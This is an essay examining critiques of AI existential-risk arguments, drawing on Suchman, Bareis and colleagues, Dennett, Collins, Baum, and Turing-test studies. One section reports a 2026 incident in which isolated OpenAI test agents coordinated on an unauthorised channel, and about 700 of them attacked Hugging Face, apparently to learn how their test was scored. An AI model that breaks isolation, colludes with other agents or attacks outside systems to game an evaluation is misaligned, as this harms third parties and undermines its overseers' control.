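Suchman took premise 4 from Helen Verran, a philosopher of science who writes of a "hardening of the categories". Suchman sees this hardening in AI techniques as well as in talk about them. The people who labelled drone footage for Project Maven had to decide what belonged in each category, but an analyst using the network saw only the category. Similarly, someone who reads that "AI will transform medicine" doesn't see the decisions about what to call AI.

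Premise 6 is the most original part of Suchman's objection. Someone who thinks AI will cure most diseases and someone who thinks it will kill everyone both assume that there is an AI and that it will do something. The more they argue, the less other people doubt either assumption. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) similarly argues that panic about a single, increasingly independent AI "inadvertently reifies the category" and amplifies the companies' own hype.

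This is a causal claim, and none of these writers measured the effect. A warning might also lead people to look harder at what particular companies are doing. If Suchman is right, the problem affects her allies too, because the name "Stop Killer Robots" describes the robots as the killers. But the campaigns she and Whittaker praised in 2021 do support her practical advice, because they opposed particular uses with identifiable buyers, which a city council can vote on more easily than on AI in general.

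Suchman's summary of the 2023 commentary does not mention extinction or loss of control. Her conclusion clearly applies to most warnings about them, since people who say "AI could destroy humanity" do not question the category "AI". It is harder to apply to Carlsmith's argument, because he writes about systems, in the plural, and specifies what they would have to be able to do. Someone could describe the same danger without using the word "AI" or assuming a single thing, by saying that a few companies may build trained networks that plan, outperform people at hacking and persuasion, and pursue aims their makers did not intend.

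The objection is more damaging to Russell's gorilla analogy, because members of a species share a common descent, while AI systems are products that rival companies own and replace every few months. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) criticise both hopeful and fearful writers for treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and compare it to electricity and the internet. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation, so events could prove at least part of it wrong.

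### Eighty-one papers on existential risk

Bareis and his colleagues examined academic papers on existential risk for this kind of reification. Bareis co-edited the book in which Suchman's 2025 chapter appeared, so he was not a neutral reader. They searched the journal databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024, found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates and read the other 188 abstracts. They kept 110 papers for close reading and then dropped 29, which left 81. At least two of the three authors read each paper. They asked how the papers defined AI and risk, how they handled time and probability, and which material and social conditions they discussed.

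On definitions, the reviewers found that many papers compare machines with people and measure progress by victories at games and by test scores. A considerable share also tied the danger to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. One author defined intelligent machines as sentient ones, and another expected AI to develop motives when it became aware of its own mortality. The reviewers complain that such papers assume, without explaining how, that machines will develop these mental states.

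They also found many calculated probabilities. In their view, a number makes a guess seem precise and its author seem like an expert on the future. Their strongest criticism is of what the papers leave out. Almost none discussed the chips, money, data centres or politics that AI depends on, and the papers treated AI development as an "autonomous agent" whose abilities would simply keep growing. One of the few exceptions was a paper by Leggett, who compared an uncontrollable AI to the capitalist economic system, a "corporate market machine" that people have already built and given the single goal of a return on capital.

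The review shows that the habit Suchman describes is common in this literature, but it reports results as "many papers" or "almost no contribution" without counts, so readers cannot tell whether a tendency appears in 20 papers or 60. It also covers only indexed journals, which excludes the texts that made the argument famous, including the books by Bostrom and Russell. The review acknowledges this limit and adds that critics of the argument also seem to publish elsewhere.

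The reviewers also conflate two claims. The first is that AI development moves by itself, and they are right that this ignores the people who fund it. The second is that a particular trained system may act on its own, which could be true even if investors paid for every step. The reviewers quote the philosopher Leonard Dung, who says dangerous systems would need to beat people at planning, persuasion, hacking and similar tasks, a definition that does not require sentience. They answer that defining machines by their abilities reflects an engineer's view of intelligence, which is true but does not make such a machine less dangerous.

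In their account of politics, the reviewers also lump together people who disagree. They say ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. But Andreessen published an essay in 2023 dismissing such fears as a moral panic, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. People who want to build powerful AI faster share some vocabulary with those who want to stop it, but the two groups want different policies.

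The most useful result is a list of questions for judging any text about existential risk. Carlsmith's report was outside the sample, but some of the questions fit it well:

| Question adapted from Bareis and colleagues | Answer for Carlsmith's report |
|---|---|
| Does the definition of AI depend on consciousness or sentience? | No. It depends on abilities, and on planning as judged by behaviour |
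| Does the author calculate the probability of catastrophe? | Yes, with a figure for each step |
| Does the author discuss economic and political conditions? | Partly. He discusses competition between developers as something that adds to the risk |
| Does the author or his employer have an interest in attention to the subject? | Yes. Open Philanthropy, where he wrote it, funds work on AI risk |

The criticism of anthropomorphism, the reviewers' main finding on definitions, does not apply to the most careful version of the argument. The criticism of invented precision does apply to it, though Carlsmith himself called his numbers highly unstable.

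A few of the 81 papers avoid the problem. Bajgar and Horenovsky base long-term AI safety on rights such as life and security of the person, and say that this works almost regardless of how "AI" is defined. A robot vacuum cleaner and a superintelligence would both have to respect those rights. Suchman could hardly object to this approach, and Bajgar and Horenovsky still worry about the long term.

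### Describing a system by its goals

Premise 3 of the existential-risk argument is about what systems with goals have reason to do. If talk of a machine's goals is only another wishful mnemonic, the premise is doubtful.

The usual defence comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in 1971 discussed how to predict a chess computer's moves. Someone could in principle work out its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but both would take far too long. It is much easier to ask which move would best help it to win and expect that one. On this view, we can describe the computer as trying to win because the predictions are usually good, and we need not claim that it feels a desire to win.

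On this view, McDermott's renaming test discredits some descriptions of machines and supports others. If Arkin's "guilt" is renamed, only a counter and a limit remain. But if the chess computer's "goal" is renamed G0034, one can still say that the computer keeps making moves that lead to G0034 and finds another route when an opponent blocks one. That description still holds because it was always about behaviour. Carlsmith defines planning in much the same way.

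Suchman's shopper can describe any trip afterwards as carrying out the list, which suggests a reply. If an observer chooses the goal after seeing the behaviour, the goal will fit whatever happened. Attributing a goal to a system is justified only if the goal predicts behaviour the observer has not yet seen, especially in new surroundings. Chess computers meet this standard easily because their surroundings are always a chessboard. Premise 3 requires a system to keep the same goal from one situation to another, such as from a test to its use in the world, which is much harder to establish.

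Suchman's allies separately object that talk of machine goals hides the people behind the machines. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, studied the public statements of influential technology commentators. They found that these commentators regularly ascribe agency to AI while obscuring the part people play in developing it, and they argue that this leaves less room for democratic control. The objection can hold even when a prediction about an AI system is accurate, because developers who correctly predict that their system will do harm still have to explain the decisions that allowed it to.

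### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a real case tested both ways of talking about AI. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The attack had run from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers had probably been its own AI agents, which were being tested for hacking ability. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation.

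METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

Headlines about the Hugging Face attack fit Suchman's objection. Agence France-Presse reported that "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack", without naming the company that ran them. Fortune called it a "rogue AI attack". One company's test had damaged another company, but a reader could easily have concluded that an AI was the attacker.

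Suchman's approach of describing the whole arrangement of people and machines explains a lot about the incident. The agents were trying to break into systems because OpenAI had set them that task as a test. They could reach an outside company and one another because the isolation had failed. Oversight was poor, since the attack lasted three days and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source only a week after it ended. This approach also makes clear who is responsible and what they should repair. A company that blamed the agents alone would have no reason to change how it runs its tests.

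However, it does not explain why the agents chose that target, since nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Nor does it explain why about 500 agents stayed out of the attack while 700 joined, unless their tasks differed in some relevant way. Most importantly, it does not show what the agents would have done if that route had been closed. Keeping the answers somewhere else would have removed their motive if they wanted the answers, but not if they wanted to understand the scoring, in which case they might have tried another route. METR's statement about what the agents wanted therefore helps engineers prevent another attack, as Dennett's defence would lead one to expect.

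Suchman's doubt about goals that people assign afterwards also applies, because METR was explaining an attack that had already happened. Its investigators had the messages the agents wrote at the time, which are much better evidence than a shopper's recollection. But a model's written reasons need not match the process that produced its actions.

The evidence is weakest on where the aim came from, which is the question that matters most for premise 3. If the test produced the aim, the same models might show nothing like it in an office, but if it came from training, they would carry it into other settings. Researchers could find out by running the same models in quite different tasks, and different models in the same test. An account in terms of companies and tests would be nearly sufficient if the behaviour depended on the set-up, but would leave out the main cause if it depended on the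 model.

In either case, the incident illustrates premise 2 because the agents did something their makers had not intended. It also shows that the danger does not depend on AI being a single thing or on anyone believing it is a new species. The attackers were many copies of software run by one company, and they worked together for a few days through a channel nobody had planned. The incident fell far short of permanent loss of control, though, because people found the agents, contained them and paused some of the company's training for two weeks.

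### Who gains from the claim

Suchman's third premise is about interests, which many critics of extinction warnings rely on much more heavily than she does. According to Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are building the systems they warn about. The AI Now Institute argues that the warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful, which attracts customers and encourages governments to race against China.

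These observations do not show whether the warnings are true, since companies can benefit from true warnings as well as false ones. But interests do affect how much weight to give to the number and fame of the people who repeat a claim. Anyone who believes in the danger mainly because the heads of AI companies do should be less confident after learning that they might say so whether or not it was true. This is no reason for people persuaded by Carlsmith's premises or METR's findings to change their minds.

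AI companies' interests are also mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests of the largest models and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis and colleagues treat the bill as a product of the existential-risk movement, since the Center for AI Safety helped to draft it. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to it. A company may like talk about how powerful its product is and still dislike a law based on that talk, so its executives' warnings are a poor guide to what it wants governments to do.

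### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Critics who say that extinction warnings serve the AI industry often add that the warnings distract from harm AI is already doing. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI doomsday scenarios obscure production outrages of today* made this charge in 2018, before ChatGPT, against a 2015 open letter on AI's benefits and pitfalls signed by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and about 8,000 others. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear mongering faculty associate says* includes Bender's remarks to the BBC that companies were telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

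As Bareis and colleagues explain the distraction argument, politicians and the public have limited attention, so attention given to a possible future is not available for a present problem. Suchman's call to study particular techniques and their effects does not depend on this argument, because she thinks the category of AI misleads people whether or not it distracts them.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they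 were about various risks.

Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not change their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. If the charge were right, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. It had plenty of room to fall, since participants were already much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so the researchers probably did not miss a large effect.

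The result is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry, which fear of extinction uses up. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, since participants read a few headlines and answered straight away. It also does not test the claim about institutions, which have limited time and money. Although a person can worry about two things at once, a parliamentary committee cannot spend the same morning on both superintelligence and benefit fraud software, and a foundation cannot give the same dollar to work on both.

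California offers some evidence of how institutions handle present and catastrophic harms together. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic AI risks. By his office's count, he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, including measures against deceptive election videos and sexual deepfakes. The legislature had passed bills on present harms while it debated catastrophic ones, and the bills on present harms fared better. One state in one year cannot show what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction, and California's legislature has more staff than most. A proper test of the charge would compare the hearings, budgets and laws of governments that took up extinction with those of governments that did not.

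## Collins's Artifictional Intelligence: social embedding and the Surrender

Five years before the extinction warnings of 2023, Harry Collins argued in *Artifictional intelligence* (2018) that people were afraid of the wrong machines. He thought the greater present danger was that people would lose sight of AI's limits and enslave themselves to "stupid computers", which he called the Surrender. Most of the book explains why computers that handle language impressively still fall short of human intelligence. Systems built since then have cast doubt on some of the predictions that follow from this explanation.

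### Intelligence as something a society has

Ambitious AI researchers mostly try to reproduce the human brain. Collins (2021) restated the book's case in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, objecting that a brain produces human intelligence only when its owner lives among other people. Feral children, who grow up without human company, do not develop normal human abilities.

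In an interview with Justin Richards for BCS, a British professional body for computing, Collins said that two drawings in the book sum up its whole argument. The first shows the brain of a person called Sam as the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes it, with layers of pattern recognisers that send signals up and down. Collins accepts this account for argument's sake. The second drawing adds a top layer made up of the pattern recognisers in the brains of everyone Sam mixes with. Sam can recognise a cricket bat because he lives in a society that has cricket bats.

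The second drawing cannot be literally right. Sam's neurons have no connection to his friends' neurons, and he would still recognise a bat if he were shipwrecked alone, because he carries what he learned in his own head. The drawing supports the weaker claim that people acquire their intelligence from a society, not that it is located there. A machine might acquire intelligence by another route, so Collins needs a reason to think that living among people is the only route that works.

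His reason concerns language, which he regards as the main vehicle of a group's knowledge. Speech is full of gaps, and when someone mutters half a sentence, listeners usually work out the rest from the situation. Collins calls this "repair". He had argued in 1990 that people also do it for machines, usually without noticing. For example, Collins is 69 inches tall, and when he multiplies 69 by 2.54 on a calculator he gets 175.26 centimetres. Nobody stays exactly that height from one breath to the next, so he reads the answer as 175. He argues that machines cannot do the same for people because they do not understand the situation.

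Collins thought deep learning came closer to social embedding than anything before it. He wrote that programs trained on the internet pick up meaning from a language that keeps changing, and he counted even the racism and sexism they pick up as evidence of "a capacity for socialisation". But these programs learn from a society's records without taking part in the society, and the records leave out whatever nobody thought to write down.

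Collins drew two conclusions, which the website Conversational Leadership quotes from the book. The first is that a computer must be a full member of ordinary human society before it can speak a language fluently, match human intelligence or pass a severe version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The second is that engineers will not make a computer a full member of society by gradually improving the techniques they had in 2018.

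These conclusions make the argument refutable. Suppose a program trained mainly on text passed a severe Turing test. The first conclusion would be false if learning from text does not count as joining a society, and the second would be false if it does.

### How much of a body a machine needs

Joining a society might require a body. Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1967 that computers would never have human-like intelligence unless they could move around and experience the world as people do. The AI researcher Doug Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been severely disabled from birth but became entirely fluent through conversation. Philosophers on Dreyfus's side answered that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back, and could draw on that.

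Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, tried to resolve the dispute by separating societies from individuals. A society needs bodies of a certain kind to develop its language. People talk about chairs because their knees bend as they do, and no one could learn to talk about tennis if no group of people could play it. But an individual can learn the language without that kind of body. Collins imagined a lion cub with the potential to speak that grew up among people. It would learn to recognise chairs as it learned the language, even though its legs are different from a human's. On this account, the task is easier for AI than Dreyfus thought, because a machine would need access to human conversation but not much of a body.

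Collins calls what such a learner gains "interactional expertise", the ability to understand and discuss a practice without being able to do it. His best evidence is his own career. He first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he attended nearly all their conferences. He could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, a physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

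Collins tried again in 2015, after several years of attending no more than about one meeting a year. He answered eight questions and asked other people to answer them for comparison. Markers gave each answer one to four points, so the maximum was 32.

| Who answered | Mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Mark from two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
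| Harry Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three other physicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists ranked Collins just behind their colleagues and well ahead of the astronomers and astrophysicists who worked alongside them. The social scientists gave everyone about the same mark, and Collins concluded that the public is very easy to fool.

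Collins arranged these tests himself and they involved few people, but they support his point against Dreyfus, because he had learned to answer like a physicist mainly by talking to physicists. They are weaker evidence about machines, since Collins already had a body, a first language and a university education when he met his first physicist. He showed that someone who already belongs to one part of society can learn to talk like a member of another through conversation, but not what a newcomer without that background would need.

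One of Collins's mistakes even counts against his own argument. In 2015 he marked the physicists down on why a detector should go underground, because he thought the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air. By then, specialists had decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins calls this an iconic example of what happens to an outsider who stops mixing with the community. But he documents the change by quoting a 2011 review article, so a program that had only read the literature could have got the answer right.

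His story about Joseph Weber is better evidence for embedding. Weber claimed in the 1960s and 1970s to have detected gravitational waves, but few physicists ended up believing him. In 1996 he published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like a potential Nobel Prize, but Weber's reputation had fallen so low that physicists ignored it. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. In 2015 he and his colleagues found that the screening software of a physics preprint server would still accept the paper. Physicists knew its standing only from one another, not from anything in the text. Collins has now put the story in print, where a program can learn it, but a community always has other such judgments that nobody has published.

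Collins thinks a society of machines could sustain a human-like culture only if its members had human-like bodies. He also thinks people who fear computers keeping them as pets must have such a society in mind, because an intelligence would need to be able to form its own culture before it was inclined to overpower its makers. That culture might be peaceful or might copy the violence of human societies, so he considered it "probably sensible" not to build such a society. He told Richards that the idea of very clever beings as power-mad came from James Bond. Premise 3 of the existential-risk argument gives a different reason to expect machines to seek power, based on their having goals and making plans, with no reference to culture.

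### Cricket, trophies and suitcases

Collins complained that people kept announcing that a machine had passed the Turing test when the test had been too easy. Seth Baum (2020), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reviewed the book in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* and found this complaint persuasive. In Collins's stricter version, as Baum describes it, highly skilled judges would ask a wide range of questions over an extended period. Collins also requires the machine to repair broken language as people do, and one chapter of the book gives examples of faulty text it would have to edit.

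For Collins, this test marks the most important boundary in AI. Machines that fail it do a person's job only because people repair their output, while a machine that passed could repair people's output just as well. He judged that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, fails the test. In a game in April 2020, it would not have asked its opponent how they were coping with the coronavirus. If a machine ever did pass, Collins wrote, he would be "delighted" and ready to say that someone had simulated human intelligence.

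He also gave readers quick tests to try on their phones, which he called "disenchantment devices". One uses the sentence "I field at short leg", which a cricketer might say about fielding close to the batter. Collins used Google Translate to put it into other languages and back. It came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, which are spoken in places where cricket is popular, but it came back as "I plant with short leg" from French and "I'm on short legs" from Chinese. Baum, who knows very little about cricket, later got "I am in short leg field" from Chinese and could see it was wrong because a verb had become a noun.

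The experiment shows how much the program depended on what speakers of each language had written. It is a less convincing test of embedding, because a translator who had spent a lifetime in Paris but never watched cricket might also get the sentence wrong. A good translator would notice that something was odd and ask, which is closer to what Collins cares about. The sentence is also of little use for testing newer systems because, as Collins says of another example, describing a machine's failure in public makes it easier for the next machine to learn the answer from the internet.

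Collins also uses a Winograd schema, a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. If a trophy will not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. The two nouns have different genders in French, so a translator has to decide which one "it" refers to. Google Translate used the masculine form, for the trophy, in both sentences.

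The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test. A program sees one sentence of each pair, chosen at random, so guessing gives 50%, while people should score close to 100%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the later results. At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019, a year after Collins's book, a program based on a language model got 72.5% of a standard set right, and in November another got 90.1%.

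Ernest Davis, who had written most of the original sentences, told Collins about this in September 2020. Collins replied in his 2021 article that it made no difference to his argument, since machines still failed at many similar problems. He called the gains "Band-aids" and thought the gap between 90% and the human score was qualitative. He had some support from the test's creators, as Davis and his co-authors concluded that a program can solve Winograd schemas without having common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and learn nothing about understanding.

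Collins can consistently say that an intelligent machine must pass this test and that passing it is not enough. But he has lost much of his explanation for the earlier failures, which was that machines did not know the social world of trophies and suitcases. By the end of 2019 programs got nine in ten of the sentences right without having become members of society. Perhaps text contained the necessary knowledge, or perhaps the sentences never required it. Either way, the old failures were poor evidence that a machine has to live among people.

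### A Turing test with lay judges

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the Turing test at the University of California San Diego with 284 people (126 students and 158 paid online workers). In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen gave some of the systems a detailed persona and told the others only to convince the interrogator that they were human. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

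| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without one | 21% |

An interrogator who could not tell the difference would pick the machine as the human half the time. Both students and online workers picked GPT-4.5 significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people it competed against.

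This was a long way from the test Collins wants. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The persona was a nerdy 19-year-old who mostly answered in fewer than five words and did not pretend to know much about the world, which gave judges very little to catch out. Few interrogators said something strange or told the system to ignore its instructions, but these approaches worked best, which fits Collins's view that machines cope badly once a conversation leaves familiar ground. In his own 2015 experiment, the social scientists could not tell physicists from one another or from non-physicists, which is another reason to distrust lay judges.

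It is less clear that tougher conditions would have changed the result. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made people better judges, though they did not recruit experts and suggest that future studies use experts and longer tests. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tested whether people could tell real online group discussions from ones written by a language model. People identified the real discussion 56% of the time against Llama 3 70B and 66% against GPT-4o, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference. But those judges read finished conversations and could not ask questions, so a skilled questioner might still benefit from more time.

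Another doubt is that the machine needed a persona, so part of its success may be due to the people who wrote that persona. Jones and Bergen consider this "a distinction without a difference", because developers could train a model to behave that way by default. Collins could reply that the persona helped mainly by lowering the judge's expectations. That reply is fair for a five-minute chat but would be much less convincing after an hour of hard questions.

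Collins's first conclusion was about severe tests, so the experiment does not refute it. But the experiment does show that a machine can pass for a person in casual conversation without having lived as one. In 2018, Collins had treated failures in everyday language as a sign of what machines lacked. Writing about ChatGPT in 2024, Collins still held that human intelligence belongs to societies, not individuals.

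### What the Surrender covers

Collins had a personal reason to dislike deferring to computers. According to Chris Timms (2018), who reviewed the book in *Computer says*, Collins had to buy another ticket because an airline's system did not recognize "Harry" and "Harold" Collins as the same person. Baum mentions a similar complaint in the book, about customer service workers who mindlessly follow their computers' instructions and so help people less than they could.

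Baum points out that psychologists already study people who wrongly defer to computers, and call the problem automation bias or automation-induced complacency. They know a good deal about it and how to reduce it, but Collins uses none of their work. Automation bias overlaps with the Surrender but is not the same. It is an error in one person's judgment, as when a nurse gives the dose a computer recommends although the chart shows that it is wrong. Researchers can measure it by giving people advice that is sometimes mistaken and counting how often they follow it. A clerk at an airline desk may make no such error. She can see that Harry is Harold, but her employer has given her no way to overrule the computer, so training her to be more sceptical would not get Collins onto the plane.

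Collins uses one word for both situations, although the first calls for better training or a better display and the second for a change in who has authority. Timms saw part of this problem. He thinks calling a computer stupid is meaningless, because it only applies rules that people devised, and he sees the danger in the power that computers give to people in large organisations. He is right about the airline ticket. His point is harder to apply to a trained network, whose rules nobody wrote, but a person still decides whether anyone may overrule the network.

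Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton School, study something closer to what Collins's word "surrender" suggests. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberate thought. They tested the idea in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Their work does not cover the airline clerk, because they study the thinking of people who are free to disagree.

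Collins's version also requires the computer to understand less than the person who defers to it, whereas for the psychologists, deferring to an automated adviser is a mistake whenever the adviser is wrong on that occasion. Whether someone is surrendering in Collins's sense therefore depends on how good the machine is. A lawyer who let a program translate a contract unchecked in 2018 was surrendering, but the same lawyer might be making a sensible choice with a much better program. The Surrender would then cover fewer cases as machines improved, even if people deferred to them far more often.

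The Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced fits Collins's idea of the Surrender well, because he could have understood a target better than the program did by reading the file. Here too, though, the army had not required anyone to read it.

### Where Baum's objections hold

Baum welcomed an outsider's view of AI. Sociologists have written little about it, and he thought Collins showed how much they could teach AI researchers about the way people talk. He added that Dreyfus, also an outsider, had turned out to be right about a lot. This is weak support, because Dreyfus was also wrong about chess.

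He objected that Collins says little about AI techniques, and that Collins's own publications make up about half of a short bibliography. This does more damage to the book's conclusion that gradual improvements to existing techniques will never be enough, because Collins has to know what those techniques can do to support it. A sociologist can argue the other conclusion, that fluency requires life in a society, from his own field. Collins admitted in 2021 that his hunches about how to build intelligent machines were not worth much.

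More reading might not have helped Collins, though. Baum recommended *Rebooting AI*, in which Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus made similar criticisms of deep learning from inside the field, and he judged Collins's case against deep learning "probably correct". One example was that deep learning struggles with the idea that pushing something off a table makes it fall. Baum thus accepted the part of the book that has aged worst, since current language models explain this easily.

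He was sceptical about embedding itself. Around 2010 he asked specialists in artificial general intelligence whether it would need a physical robot, a virtual one or only a text or voice connection, and most thought text or voice would probably be enough. People who hope to build such a system may be inclined to think it needs less, but the results since 2019 have supported their view more than Collins's.

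Baum also questioned whether language should be the main test of AI. Collins chose it because language makes culture possible and so separates people from other animals, but that is not an obvious reason to care about it in a machine. The objection holds, and it matters for the existential-risk argument because Premise 1 concerns abilities such as hacking, engineering and military strategy. A machine could be very good at these and still be bad at conversation, just as AlphaZero plays chess better than any human without being able to converse.

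Baum was also right that Collins never discusses the Surrender in any depth and that it "should not have been featured in the book's title". Collins gives it a single paragraph in the 2021 article. The research on automation bias is more informative about how often people defer to bad systems and what employers should do about it.

Baum is mostly right about ethics. Collins wants AI to be run more like gravitational-wave physics, and Baum calls this bad advice for a field that has long given too little attention to its effects on society. Collins weakened his case by telling Richards that many people who are "really obsessed with ethics are scoundrels", though he was complaining mainly about the approvals that sociologists need for their research, and he accepted the need for some oversight.

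A year after Baum's review, Collins explained more fully what he hoped AI would learn from physics. Gravitational-wave physicists detected a promising signal on 14 September 2015 and spent five months looking for flaws before they announced it. Collins wanted AI researchers to be as strict with their own claims, and he criticised the company behind GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, for refusing to let Marcus and Davis test it. He also thought that honest science gives democracies a check on populist leaders. That is an argument about society, so Baum's charge fits the article less well than the book. But the article covers only whether researchers tell the truth about what they have made. A company could describe a powerful model honestly and still have to decide whether it was safe to release, a kind of decision that gravitational-wave physicists have never faced with a signal.

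## Collins on large language models, 2024 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Collins asked it who he was. It replied fluently and listed six books as his. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. Collins reported this in 2024 as an example of what large language models lack. But he also had to explain how a program could learn from text to write as well as most people, which his 2018 book had not prepared readers for.

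### The missing childhood

Collins recalled that the rules in the expert systems of the 1980s stayed fixed once they were written, while society went on changing. A neural network finds patterns for itself, and when it learns from language, it finds patterns that people put there. Collins calls this "implicit supervision", because nobody gives the network the answers but human culture has arranged the material. He concluded that language models go through something much closer to socialisation than any earlier program did.

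Collins still held that a machine needs socialisation to match human intelligence, but he changed his account of what machines miss, explaining it with the "fractal model" of society. A fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole, like the florets of a cauliflower. In the model, a society is a large group containing smaller groups, which contain smaller ones still. Everyone belongs to the largest group, whose members share a native language, a moral code and a sense of what is clean and dirty. Within it are groups such as Christians, farm workers and scientists. Scientists include physicists, and physicists include those who study gravitational waves.

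The parts resemble the whole because people join every group the same way, by immersing themselves in its conversation. Collins compares a person to a thermometer, which takes on the temperature of the liquid it is in. A group in this sense has tacit knowledge that outsiders lack. Physicists are such a group, since few outsiders could pass for a physicist among them, but people who wear shoelaces are not, since anyone could pass for a shoelace wearer by lying.

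People join these groups in a rough order. A small child learns to speak and acquires moral concepts in the family, then learns to write and picks up some technical ideas at school. Universities and apprenticeships teach the language and skills of specialists. A language model enters this sequence most of the way through school, because it starts with writing, and is then trained on text from every group on the internet.

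Collins thinks the most important thing a language model misses by not growing up in a home is the idea of truth. Parents call the same object by the same name every time. If they called a rattle "rattle" one day and "dog" the next, the child would never learn to name things, and might never learn that there is a stable world to describe. Collins suggests that consistent naming is how people first learn that a statement can be right or wrong, and that their moral sense grows from it. Scientists at the frontier of research similarly work in small groups whose members trust one another, keep strangers out and agree on what they are looking at.

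Collins attributes both the fluent writing of large language models and their invented facts to the internet text they learn from. Nearly everyone who wrote that text is fluent, but they disagree about almost everything else, since anyone can post online and people with extreme views can attract a large following.

Collins also argues that lack of consciousness is not the models' real problem. He imagines a conscious baby, born able to read, whose only introduction to the world is the internet. He thinks it would form no stable picture of the world either.

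Collins calls the claim about how children learn truth a speculation, and he cites no studies of infants to support it. A simpler explanation for the invented books is that training rewards a model for producing likely text, which includes plausible titles whether or not the books exist. If that is the whole cause, developers could reduce the problem by training models to admit ignorance, without giving them anything like a childhood.

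Developers already correct models after initial training, which Collins calls "retrospective socialisation". They pay people to rank a model's answers or label toxic passages, then train the model on those judgments. Collins sees the developers as surrogate parents, and their methods as a partial return to the AI of the 1980s, because people are again inserting their judgments by hand.

Collins thinks that to get a human-like moral compass, a machine would have to grow up in a family, as some apes did when researchers tried to teach them language. It would have to understand speech and recognise objects at least as well as a physically disabled child does. He thought such abilities "no longer seem beyond the reach of future technology", so engineers might close the gap he described in 2024.

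### Models that align people

Developers use "alignment" to mean making a model behave in line with human values. Collins warned that people could instead come to align with the models. He argues that people get their knowledge and values from the groups they talk with, and that these groups stay distinct because outsiders cannot easily join the conversation. A language model writes so much like a member that people may not notice it has never been one. If models supply enough of a group's conversation, its members will absorb whatever values the text carries, which Collins says are either none or those of the models' "hidden controllers".

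He found this prospect more frightening than machines that enslave people, because slaves know they are slaves and can revolt. He feared that people would no longer distinguish true from false. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought such people were the ideal subjects for totalitarian rule.

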